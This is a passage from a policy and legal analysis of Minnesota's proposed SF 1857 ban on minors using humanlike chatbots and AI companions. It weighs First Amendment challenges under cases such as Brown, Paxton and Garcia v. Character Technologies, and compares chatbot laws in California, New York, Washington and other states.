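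The best argument for a ban is that design rules require a company to make a chatbot safe in conversations nobody can predict. In the SAFE-Teen tests, a prompt with safety instructions sharply reduced romantic talk and emotional dependence but did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk. With companion chatbots, the emotional bond is both the source of the risk and what the company is selling, so a design rule strict enough to remove the bond would amount to a ban. Common Sense Media's position in *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) is that AI companionship is not safe for anyone under 18.

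The best argument for design rules is that they can protect children who get past the age check. After a ban, a 14-year-old who wants to keep using a companion chatbot has a reason to claim to be 20, and the company then treats her as an adult. If the law requires the chatbot to respond properly to suicidal users of any age, that rule still protects her, and it continues to do so after she turns 18, when a ban would no longer apply to her. Design rules lose this advantage if they protect only users the company knows to be minors, because they then depend on the same age checks as a ban.

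Maye Quade answered in March that companies had yet to adopt meaningful safeguards. This was somewhat overstated even then, since Character.AI had already ended open-ended chat for minors and OpenAI had begun predicting users' ages. But Character.AI acted under legal pressure, and testers have found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's measures, so she had good reason not to rely on voluntary action.

Her distrust of the companies is also a problem for her own bill. SF 1857 would rely on them to build the age checks, and in Australia some of the largest technology companies had still not asked many children their age three months after the law required them to act. Companies might be as slow to follow design rules, but a regulator can check those more easily from outside by posing as a teenager, sending a chatbot the same messages every month and reading the replies. Minnesota would need the company's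 records or a survey like Australia's to find out how many minors had got past an age check.

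## Whether the First Amendment would allow the ban

Technology companies would probably challenge SF 1857 under the First Amendment, which bars states as well as the federal government from abridging freedom of speech. NetChoice has already challenged most state laws on minors' use of social media. A court would first ask whether the ban restricts protected speech, then decide how strong a justification the state needs. Under current precedent, the ban on humanlike chatbots would probably fail. A ban limited to AI companions would have a better chance, though no court appears to have ruled on one.

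### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The best-known ruling comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. Character.AI, its founders, Google and Google's parent company asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case before either side had produced evidence. In ruling on those motions, Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true.

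Character.AI compared its chatbot's output to media that the First Amendment already protects. Conway replied that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech," according to Courthouse News. In her view, the company had to explain how a chatbot resembles those media, not just point to some resemblance.

Many accounts overstate how broad this May 2025 order is. Courthouse News reported that Conway said the company's language models are not speech. She wrote only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech, and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the heading of that part of the order adds "at this stage." Even AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), which criticizes the ruling, takes it to mean that the answer "might be no." Conway could still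 have decided that the output is speech after seeing evidence of how the system works. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had urged her not to dismiss the case before such evidence existed.

Conway also allowed Character.AI to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to WUFT (2025), though she did not accept the company's other First Amendment argument.

The case settled out of court, as Bomboy notes, with no further ruling on either point. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* dates the settlements by Google and Character.AI to January 2026. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which would not bind a Minnesota judge, and no later ruling appears to have resolved the question.

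A company challenging SF 1857 could argue that its chatbot's output is the company's own speech. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) compares a developer to a newspaper editor because the developer selects the training data, sets the model's objectives and decides what it should refuse to write. The comparison relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media platforms choose which posts to show. It is imperfect because an editor can read an article before printing it, while nobody at OpenAI reads a reply before the user does. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), a law review article by a University of Houston professor, takes the opposite view, but accepts that a law on tools that help people speak can burden speech indirectly, and that the First Amendment still applies to such a law, though less strictly.

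Chatbot users also engage in speech. A 16-year-old who writes a story with a Character.AI persona contributes half of the text, and a ban would end that exchange. The state could answer that she is still free to write the story without a chatbot, so this argument may not be enough to win a case on its own.

The right to receive information is a better basis for a challenge because it doesn't require a human author. Barthold's most useful example is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let the post office withhold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court based its decision on the reader's rights. Some of the other cases Barthold cites are weaker support. One protected a man's possession of obscene films partly because he kept them at home. In another, on removing books from school libraries,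 only four justices joined the main opinion.

A court would probably conclude that SF 1857 restricts speech, since the bill's whole purpose is to stop minors from receiving certain conversations. The court could do so without deciding whether a language model "speaks."

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

Courts use strict scrutiny, the harder test, for most laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must show that it has a compelling interest, such as preventing deaths, and that no less restrictive law would serve that interest as well, which few laws can satisfy. Courts use intermediate scrutiny for laws that limit speech for reasons unrelated to its content, such as caps on loudspeaker volume. These laws must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but they need not be the least restrictive option.

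The best precedent for opponents of SF 1857 is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors, and the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down. As Barthold recounts, the Court held that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them but have no "free-floating power to restrict ideas to which children may be exposed." The Court considered it irrelevant that players take part in the violence on screen. It also found California's evidence insufficient because the studies showed a correlation between violent games and aggression but did not establish that the games caused it.

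*Brown* is a poor fit for SF 1857 in one respect, because people write a video game's story in advance and every buyer gets much the same product, while a companion chatbot responds to an individual child's messages and can remember their secrets. Minnesota could argue that the danger comes from this relationship rather than from any idea the chatbot expresses. Barthold would answer that the Court in *Brown* refused to create new categories of speech that states may keep from minors, however worried legislators were.

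Minnesota would prefer to rely on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because Texas could already keep minors away from that material and, in the justices' view, the age check burdened adults only incidentally. Barthold argues that the decision covers only material that is obscene for minors and that other speech keeps its full protection.

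On that reading, *Paxton* would support only part of SF 1857. Barthold accepts that a state can probably forbid chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with minors. But the bill would also bar a chatbot that helps with algebra in an affectionate tone, and that speech is nothing like the sexually explicit material at issue in *Paxton*.

### Rulings on social media accounts

Courts have heard far more cases about social media than about chatbots. The closest 2026 case about an AI law seems to be a lawsuit against Colorado by xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. According to Cato Institute's *Cato Expert* (2026), xAI claims that the state's AI law would silence speech that conflicts with the state's views. The case concerns what content a state may demand or discourage, so it would not settle whether a state can bar minors from using a chatbot.

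The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, was considering several laws on minors' social media use in 2026. Its rulings on them will matter most for the state, but it does not appear to have issued any by late October.

The oldest of these cases concerns Arkansas's Act 689, which would have required age checks for new social media users and parental consent for those under 18. In *NetChoice v. Griffin* (2025), federal judge Timothy Brooks permanently blocked the law. He applied strict scrutiny because the law depended partly on what kind of content a platform carried and who was speaking, according to Bloomberg Government's *Arkansas Social Media Verification Law Struck Down by Judge*. He wrote that Act 689 did not target harmful content and "simply impedes access to content writ large." SF 1857 is open to the same criticism because it would block minors from a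 chatbot's chemistry explanations as well as its romantic messages.

Arkansas then passed two laws aimed at how platforms work. Act 900 prohibits practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors. A judge blocked it in April 2026, finding that NetChoice would probably succeed in arguing that this phrase is too vague, according to Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026). Act 901 would let parents sue over algorithms or design features that could cause a user to attempt suicide or develop an eating disorder, among other harms. A judge blocked it in December 2025. Both laws were before the Eighth Circuit in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026).

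Nebraska's law requires platforms to verify ages and obtain a parent's consent before anyone under 18 opens an account. In June 2026, Judge John Gerrard blocked both requirements, finding that they probably violated the rights of users and companies, but left in place a dashboard for parents to monitor a child's account (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). Nebraska appealed, arguing that the First Amendment does not protect speech with minors when their parents object (MediaPost, *Nebraska Battles Tech Industry Over Social Media Restrictions*, 2026). Even if the Eighth Circuit agrees, the argument would do little to help defend SF 1857, which bars minors from using a chatbot even when a parent wants to allow it.

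Other appeals courts have recently become more favorable to the states. NetChoice used to win most of these cases but has started to lose some, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026).

| Law | Limit on minors | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, Act 689 | Age checks; parental consent under 18 | Judge struck it down, March 2025; state appealed |
| Mississippi | Age checks; parental consent under 18 | Supreme Court let the state enforce it during the case, August 2025 |
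| Virginia | One hour a day for under-16s | Judge blocked it, February 2026; state appealed |
| Nebraska | Age checks; parental consent under 18 | Judge blocked both, June 2026; state appealed |
| Ohio | Parental consent under 16 | Sixth Circuit restored it, June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Parental consent under 18 | Appeals court revived NetChoice's challenge, August 2026 |
| Georgia | Age checks; parental consent under 16 | Eleventh Circuit rejected the challenge, October 2026 |
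| Florida | No accounts under 14; parental consent at 14 and 15 | Eleventh Circuit found it likely constitutional, October 2026 |

Florida's law is the closest of these to SF 1857, because it keeps the youngest users out even if their parents consent. It applies to platforms with "addictive features." MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) quotes the Eleventh Circuit's remark that the law is as likely to affect Truth Social as Instagram. That suggests the judges thought the law regulates features and doesn't favor any viewpoint. However, a 13-year-old without an account can often still read public posts, and SF 1857's age limit is four years higher than Florida's.

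Some of the states' wins in these cases do not establish that their laws are constitutional in every use. In the Georgia case, NetChoice brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law as a whole. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody*, the challenger must show that the law has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones. The Eleventh Circuit found that NetChoice had not even supplied a full list of its members covered by the law, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026).

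A trade group challenging SF 1857 would have the same difficulty, because the bill could cover products as different as Character.AI, a shop's service bot and a talking toy. Minnesota could point to situations where applying the ban is probably constitutional, such as stopping a chatbot from engaging a 13-year-old in sexual role play. OpenAI could avoid much of this difficulty by challenging the ban only as it applies to ChatGPT, but a victory would protect only ChatGPT.

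The challenger must also be entitled to assert the rights at stake. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026) reports that a split Sixth Circuit held that NetChoice could not litigate the rights of children who use social media. In *Garcia*, however, Conway let Character.AI assert its users' rights. Users' right to receive information may be the best argument against SF 1857, so opponents would be wise to include a teenager among the plaintiffs.

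The Sixth Circuit also warned that it was not endorsing a state's power to censor information about American history or medical services, according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court restores Ohio social media restrictions for minors*. A minor might ask ChatGPT about either subject.

### Applying the tests to the bill

Minnesota's interest in preventing suicide and self-harm is compelling under either test. Barthold agrees that preventing suicide qualifies but doubts that a state has a compelling interest in limiting minors to "speech legislators deem emotionally safe." The state would therefore do better to defend SF 1857 as a way to prevent injuries rather than attachment.

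Minnesota would then need evidence of injuries, and *Brown* suggests that surveys linking chatbot use to distress would not be enough under strict scrutiny. The tests with invented teenagers are better evidence of danger, but opponents could reply that the tests do not measure injuries to real children. Intermediate scrutiny gives legislators more room to act on incomplete evidence.

The bill also bans harmless uses. Barthold notes that a teenager might use a companion for role play, religious discussion or ordinary conversation, and that SF 1857 would end all of these because some minors have harmful exchanges. The bill has no exemption for schoolwork either. It is too narrow in another way, since a phone's built-in assistant may be as affectionate as a Character.AI persona and remain exempt. That makes it harder to argue that affectionate software is too dangerous for anyone under 18.

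The ban would also burden adults, who would have to pass age checks. A court that treated chatbots like pornography under *Paxton* might accept this burden. But if chatbot conversations are fully protected speech, Barthold argues, a burden on adults' access triggers strict scrutiny just as a ban would. Returning the postcard in *Lamont* was a far smaller inconvenience than uploading a passport. Still, several states are enforcing age checks on social media while appeals continue. In July 2026, the Supreme Court declined to block Texas's app store law during its appeal, according to Inside Privacy, though such orders do not decide whether a law is constitutional.

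The duty to "ensure" that minors stay out makes the burden worse. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made booksellers liable for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. Under that rule, booksellers would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. SF 1857 would similarly make companies liable even if they did not know a user was a minor, so a cautious company would turn away adults who had not proved their age. Requiring only reasonable efforts to keep minors out would weaken this objection while preserving the ban.

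Under strict scrutiny, a court could strike down SF 1857 solely because milder rules are available. Barthold thinks a law requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line could survive. He suggests that a ban on chatbots falsely claiming to be human might also survive, and he prefers controls that let parents adjust a chatbot to their child. Minnesota would have to show that such rules would not protect minors as well as the ban. Both sides could cite SAFE-Teen, where safety instructions did not help with indirect signs of suicide risk but greatly reduced companion-like behavior.

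Milder rules can also raise constitutional problems. HF 4452, for example, would require operators of companion chatbots to block users after certain messages about self-harm. Barthold objects to a similar feature of California's chatbot law, which he reads as pushing companies to end such conversations. He calls this censorship that might abandon someone at the worst moment. He would require a crisis referral but let the conversation continue. NetChoice told senators that SF 4997, the Senate companion to HF 4452, was also "constitutionally suspect."

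The ban could also be challenged as too vague. A law must give people fair notice of what it forbids, and courts are especially strict when uncertainty could lead people to avoid lawful speech. SF 1857's test is what a reasonable person would believe a chatbot was conveying, which is clearer than Arkansas's phrase about evoking compulsive behavior because it doesn't depend on each user's reaction. Character.AI would have trouble claiming that it couldn't tell whether the bill covered a persona that professes love, but OpenAI would have a much better claim about "I'd love to help," especially with a possible $5 million penalty. The Georgia decision offers Minnesota little help. The Eleventh Circuit rejected a ruling that "commercially reasonable" age checks were too vague, but only because the trial judge had raised the issue when NetChoice had not.

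### The argument that the bill regulates design

Minnesota's best reply is that SF 1857 regulates how companies build a product and leaves every idea available to minors. A 15-year-old could still get the same facts about suicide, religion or sex education from an impersonal chatbot, and would lose only the simulated person. Maye Quade has made a version of this argument in an editorial, comparing a company whose chatbot encourages suicide to a carmaker that sells cars with faulty brakes.

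The Arkansas Attorney General (2026) makes a similar argument in defending Act 900 before the Eighth Circuit. According to his brief, the law sets children's accounts to the highest privacy and safety settings, pauses notifications at night and forbids conduct intended to addict children. Most of these requirements can be described without mentioning what anyone says on the platform. If the Eighth Circuit accepts the argument, Minnesota could ask for intermediate scrutiny on the same basis.

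Parts of SF 1857's companion definition fit this description. A notification urging a child to return for emotional support interrupts the child regardless of its exact wording, and offering intimacy only to paying users is a sales practice. Other parts depend on what the chatbot says, because someone must read a reply to decide whether its praise is excessive or whether it invites emotional attachment.

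The chatbot definition depends even more on what the product says. A product that says "I was worried about your essay" might fall under the ban because the message conveys an emotion, while "Your essay is due tomorrow" would not trigger it. If a judge has to read the messages to decide whether the law applies, the judge will probably treat the law as a restriction on content. Minnesota could respond that a fake emotion is a product feature, like a flashing light on a slot machine. But the First Amendment protects novels and films, which are also full of invented emotions.

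The design argument is therefore much stronger for companions than for chatbots in general. A bill that barred minors from products built to create dependence, and defined those products by their notifications, payment schemes and design goals, might get intermediate scrutiny. If it did, it would have a reasonable chance of surviving, because companions have done poorly in safety tests. The broader ban would probably get strict scrutiny and fail, at least for ChatGPT. A court could try to strike down clause (a) and save the companion ban in clause (b), but clause (b) also forbids access to "chatbots," so the problems with that definition would remain.

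### SF 4114

Maye Quade's proposed amendment to the state constitution would not save the ban under the First Amendment. Article I, section 3 of the state constitution lets "all persons" freely speak, write and publish their views. The amendment, Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4114* (2026), would add that this right "does not apply to artificial intelligence." Voters would have seen slightly different wording on the 2026 ballot, that AI "does not have the right to free speech."

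A voter could easily agree that a program has no rights, but the proposed sentence could also leave a person's own speech unprotected whenever they used AI to produce it. Maye Quade rejects that reading. According to Bomboy, she wrote in the editorial that AI programs "aren't people, they are platforms built by people," and asked whether Minnesotans wanted their constitution to protect a billionaire whose app encourages a child to die by suicide.

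John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) told The Center Square that dealing with harmful uses of AI is a legitimate goal. But he worries that if people lose their constitutional protection whenever they use a tool, the government gains power over those who build and use it. He expected legislation limiting AI-related speech to "absolutely" face court challenges.

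Barthold considers a narrower reading, in which the amendment covers only AI agents acting without human direction, such as those that post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He objects to the amendment even on that reading, arguing that people have a right to read what the agents write. If it also covers people who use AI, he argues, it resembles Minnesota's former special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers use, which the Supreme Court struck down.

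Under the Supremacy Clause, federal constitutional rights prevail over any conflicting state law, including a state constitution. A state therefore cannot reduce those rights by amending its own constitution, though it may add to them, as Kevin Frazier points out in a post for the Cato Institute. Montana, for example, guarantees a right to examine public documents, and 24 states protect hunting and fishing. Frazier concludes that the Minnesota amendment would have had little chance of being enforced even if voters had approved it.

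SF 4114 could still have had some effect on SF 1857. A company can challenge a state law under both the state and federal constitutions, and Minnesota's courts may interpret their own free speech clause more broadly than federal judges interpret the First Amendment. SF 4114 might have blocked the state claim but not the federal one. It would not have changed the outcome in Maye Quade's example, because Character.AI relied on the First Amendment in a federal court in Florida.

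### Lawsuits over Minnesota's existing laws

Minnesota is already defending several technology laws in court. One is its 2023 deepfake law, which covers sexual images and deceptive election videos; the lawsuits challenge the election provisions. Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos, and Mary Franson, a Republican legislator, asked a federal judge to block those provisions. The judge refused in January 2025 because Kohls's labeled parodies fell outside the law and Franson had waited too long to sue, without deciding whether the law was constitutional. The social media company X sued separately that April.

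NetChoice has sued the state twice. According to Law360's docket page, *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025), it filed the first case on June 30, 2025, over a law requiring platforms to disclose how they rank and assess content. The second case challenges a 2025 law that requires social media platforms to show users a mental health warning. NetChoice announced the suit in April 2026 in *Free Speech Online in Minnesota Doesn't Need Government Censorship Labels* (2026).

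The dispute over the warning label is about compelled speech, which is speech the government forces someone to make. NetChoice argues that the label forces platforms to express "the government's preferred message," according to MPR News (2026). Suicide Awareness Voices of Education, which testified for the chatbot ban, supports the label and condemned the lawsuit. Legislators have compared the label to the warnings on tobacco and alcohol. In its amended complaint, NetChoice (2026) relies on an injunction against a similar Colorado law. A judge there found in November 2025 that requiring platforms to warn minors about health effects probably violated the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025).

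Minnesota has asked the court to dismiss the case. NetChoice opposes the request, arguing that the law turns companies into "mouthpieces" for the state, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. The outcome may not reveal much about SF 1857, because a warning label, unlike a ban, leaves the platform open to everyone. The label law took effect on July 1, 2026, but no warnings appeared on the sites that MPR News (2026) checked that morning, and the attorney general said he was not yet enforcing it while the challenge continued. A chatbot ban could likewise take effect but change nothing for months if it is challenged in court.

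The Eighth Circuit's decision on Nebraska's social media law may affect Minnesota's new social media law, HF 4138, sooner than it affects any chatbot ban. Both laws combine age checks with parental approval. If the court upholds Nebraska's law, supporters of a chatbot ban would have a constitutional reason, as well as a political one, to add parental consent to their next bill.

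## What other states and Congress have done

TechNet said at the March 2026 hearing that a ban would make Minnesota "an outlier," and supporters of a new bill would also have to answer that charge. It was accurate in March, but other states have since passed much stricter laws. By December it was true only of the broadest part of SF 1857, the ban on humanlike chatbots of every kind.

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted chatbot laws in 15 states, of which only Iowa borders Minnesota. California then added two in September and New York added one in October, bringing the total to at least 19. A later edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states for 2026, up from 98 earlier in the year.

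Most of these laws regulate how a chatbot behaves. Twelve of the 16 on the earlier list require reminders at set intervals, usually every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human or that the user should take a break. None of the 16 appears to bar minors from humanlike chatbots in general.

### Reminders and crisis protocols in California

California's SB 243 is an example of the mildest approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and his office presented it as part of a package that would protect children while letting innovation continue (California Governor's Office, 2025).

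According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), the law covers companion chatbots, which it defines as those that give adaptive, humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs." ChatGPT arguably fits that description even though OpenAI sells it as a tool. The law exempts bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service, and game characters that stay on the subject of the game. It also exempts some smart speakers, but only if they don't sustain a relationship with the user or produce replies likely to elicit an emotional response. The device exemption in SF 1857 has no such condition.

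California requires companion chatbot companies to have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal messages from any user. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) lists the extra duties toward minors: telling them that they are talking to AI, reminding them to take breaks and preventing sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

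Under SB 243, if a 15-year-old talks to a companion chatbot for four hours and mentions wanting to die, the company's protocol should refer her to a crisis line, as it should for a user of any age. The company must remind her to take a break after three hours only if it knows she is a minor, so she may never see a reminder if she registered as a 20-year-old. The law also does not stop the chatbot from telling her that it will be lonely without her.

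New York's first AI companion law, which took effect in November 2025, has the same two main parts. WSHU (2025) reports that companies must refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to a crisis center and remind all users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. Only the state attorney general enforces it, and the fines help pay for suicide prevention.

### Limits on manipulation in Washington

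Washington's HB 2225 adds limits on how companion chatbots may try to keep a minor's attention. Companies must remind all users every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, and remind minors every hour, according to Gluck and Fryc. If they know a user is a minor or direct the product at minors, they must also take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques. These include urging a minor to return for emotional support, praising them excessively to build attachment, posing as a romantic partner, and expressing loneliness or guilt when the minor tries to leave.

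SF 1857 also uses the first two techniques to help define an AI companion. Washington requires a company to remove these techniques but lets it keep teenagers as customers. Under SF 1857, using the techniques would help show that the company must exclude teenagers altogether.

The Washington law would prohibit the "lonely without you" message in the example above if the company knew the girl was 15. It doesn't require companies to check ages, so a minor could get around it with a false birth date as easily as they could get around California's break reminders. Its enforcement is closer to that in Minnesota's bill, because a violation counts as an unfair practice under Washington's consumer protection act, which lets both the attorney general and injured people sue.

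### California's veto and the law that followed

California had already considered something close to a ban. AB 1064, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, originally would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children and made developers classify their systems by risk, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Legislators narrowed the bill before it reached Governor Newsom. The final version would have prohibited offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm.

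Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally bar minors from these products completely. His concern had a technical basis, since it would be hard to show that a language model can't give a harmful reply. SF 1857 would intentionally impose the kind of ban Newsom wanted to avoid.

Eleven months later, he signed a different bill, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It requires time limits for minors, built-in mental health resources and safety plans, according to CalMatters. A company whose chatbot detects a threat of self-harm must alert the child's parents and may be liable if it fails to act. Operators must also verify users' ages and carry out a safety audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The bill defines a child as anyone under 18, according to GovBuddy.

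SB 1119 also removes the duties in SB 243 that applied only when a company knew a user was a minor, according to CalMatters' bill page. If the age check works, that closes the gap in the example of the 15-year-old who registered as 20. The parental alert could matter even more, because most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody. But some teenagers may stop confiding in a chatbot once they know it could tell their parents, and it is unclear whether they would then confide in a person.

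OpenAI supported SB 1119 and said it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools." Its support doesn't show that the law is weak, since the company accepted age checks, audits and possible liability. This suggests that OpenAI may most want to avoid losing minors as users. Legislators had also worked on a companion bill, AB 2023, but SB 1119 became Chapter 190 of the year's statutes.

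### New York's list of unsafe features

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the strictest of the general chatbot laws, S9051B, on October 28, 2026. The Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes the law's restrictions as "farther-reaching" than earlier ones. The law bars companies from offering minors 12 kinds of features, and it treats anyone whose age the company hasn't checked as a minor.

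The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers more products than SF 1857. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. ChatGPT is therefore covered even if it writes plainly. A customer service or research bot is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics. The law has no exemption for schools or for phones with built-in assistants.

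Several of the forbidden features involve pretending to be a person. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, is alive or has human emotions, or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with them. It may not present replies as its own opinions, flatter the user or ask unprompted questions about their feelings. Other forbidden features are directly dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or secrecy about the conversations. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship to the list.

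One item would bar a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. A companion chatbot could no longer ask about last week's argument with a friend, which would remove much of what makes it feel continuous. But the rule might also stop a tutoring chatbot from remembering that a student has dyslexia, which could make it less useful to students who need it to adapt.

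Under New York's age rule, a company may offer the 12 features only if it doesn't actually know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to determine that they aren't one. If a 16-year-old passes a proper check with her sister's driver's license, the company has probably complied with New York's rule, but it would arguably have violated Minnesota's SF 1857.

Until the state issues detailed rules, companies must use a reasonable age-check method that guards against evasion. They can accept a user's claim to be a minor but not a claim to be an adult. They must offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't require a government document or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. SF 1857 has none of these privacy rules.

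| User | Under New York's law | Under SF 1857, if the product counts as a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 15-year-old | Can use it without the 12 features | Cannot use it |
| Adult who passes an age check | Can use the full version | Can use it |
| Adult who refuses an age check | Can use it without the 12 features | Probably cannot use it |

The last row matters for privacy and free speech. An adult in New York who doesn't want to send anyone a selfie or passport can still ask ChatGPT about an illness, though the reply will have to be less personal.

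Lawmakers weakened the bill in some ways before passing it. The January text from the New York State Senate would have let injured people sue and seek punitive damages. If a user had done something self-destructive that a chatbot encouraged, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. Proving this would otherwise be the hardest part of a family's case. The January text also prohibited chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" when talking to minors. Lawmakers removed all of these provisions from the final text. However, they made the bill stricter on flattery. The first version restricted flattery only when a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, while the final version restricts any flattery.

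Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The office can also seek compensation for harm and make a company destroy unlawfully collected data and algorithms trained on it. The text doesn't define what counts as one violation or cap the total penalty in a case. At $25,000 each, 200 violations would reach Minnesota's proposed $5 million. If each affected child counted as one violation, a company that gave 10,000 minors a forbidden feature could owe $250 million.

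New York's bill passed the Assembly unanimously despite strong opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Business Council, a New York business group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The objection is almost the same as TechNet's to SF 1857, even though New York's bill left minors free to use chatbots without the listed features. Regulating design instead of access therefore doesn't guarantee that industry groups will stop calling such bills bans.

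A better objection comes from Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that the forbidden behaviors are broadly worded and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. "Your second paragraph is stronger than your first" could be a personal opinion or normal feedback on an essay. Minnesota's "humanity, sentience, emotions, or desires" test has a similar problem, but a mistake in applying it would decide whether a student can use the product at all.

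### Bans on access in one setting

California has passed SB 867, which bans making or selling toys with companion chatbots until January 1, 2031. The ban applies to products designed, marketed or made for play by children under 16. Senator Steve Padilla's office describes it as a pause that gives lawmakers time to set rules before a new class of products reaches children. The Assembly passed the bill 74–1, and the Senate approved the final version 39–0.

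California's law avoids the hardest problem in SF 1857, because a store that can't sell a talking toy to anyone doesn't have to find out who will play with it. But parents who want such a toy have no way to consent to it. The law is also stricter on toys than Minnesota's bill, whose device exemption might allow talking toys.

New York's legislature has passed its own toy bill, S 9408, according to Gluck and Fryc. The state's fiscal 2027 budget law, S 9008C, addresses AI companions on social media platforms. Such a rule can keep a companion out of an app that teenagers use every day, but it doesn't apply to the same companion on its own website.

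### How Minnesota's bill compares

The table sets one law of each type beside the second engrossment of SF 1857.

| Law | Covered systems | Age checks | Penalties | Enforcer | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | None; extra duties toward known minors | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation | Injured people | January 1, 2026 |
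| Washington HB 2225 | AI companion chatbots | None; extra duties toward known minors or in products aimed at them | Those in the consumer protection act | Attorney general and injured people | January 1, 2027 |
| New York S9051B | Nearly all conversational generative AI | Required before offering any of 12 features | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus compensation | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
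| California SB 867 | Toys with companion chatbots | None needed | Same as SB 243 | Injured people | January 1, 2027, to January 1, 2031 |
| Minnesota SF 1857 (not enacted) | Humanlike generative chatbots and AI companions | No set method, but companies must "ensure" minors stay out | Damages; civil penalty of up to $5 million | Attorney general and injured people | January 15, 2027 |

Minnesota's bill, SF 1857, would have let people sue, as California and Washington do. Its penalty for a single violation is large, but the total could be smaller than New York's in a case involving many children. It also covers fewer products than New York's law. It differs mainly in barring minors from the chatbots instead of removing features, and in making no allowance for a company that checked ages carefully and was deceived.

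TechNet's claim also assumes that other states have settled on a sensible norm. Technology companies helped shape that norm, McQue reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026), so a state could be an outlier partly because it rejected the exemptions they wanted.

Ambrose (2026), writing for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, repeats the industry's objection to a patchwork of state laws. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose also objects to copying age verification and blanket bans from social media laws, and recommends parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

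New York's law weakens the patchwork argument against Minnesota's bill in particular. From January 1, 2027, companies need a version of their chatbots for New York minors that does not suggest it is human or has emotions. That version would probably fall outside Minnesota's definition of a chatbot, so OpenAI could offer it in both states. A companion service could not easily offer such a version, so New York's list of forbidden features may come close to banning companions for minors in practice.

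### Bills that failed

Legislatures and governors have also rejected or abandoned chatbot bills, though few of these outcomes count clearly against a ban. Gluck and Fryc list nine bills that passed at least one chamber and then became inactive or were vetoed. One of them, Washington's SB 5984, failed only because the legislature instead advanced HB 2225, a House bill with nearly the same provisions that became law.

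Maine's LD 2162 is the closest of the nine to SF 1857 because it was meant to keep children away from humanlike chatbots and social AI companions. It went inactive after passing at least one chamber. Maine's existing chatbot law, LD 1727, only requires disclosure that the chatbot isn't human.

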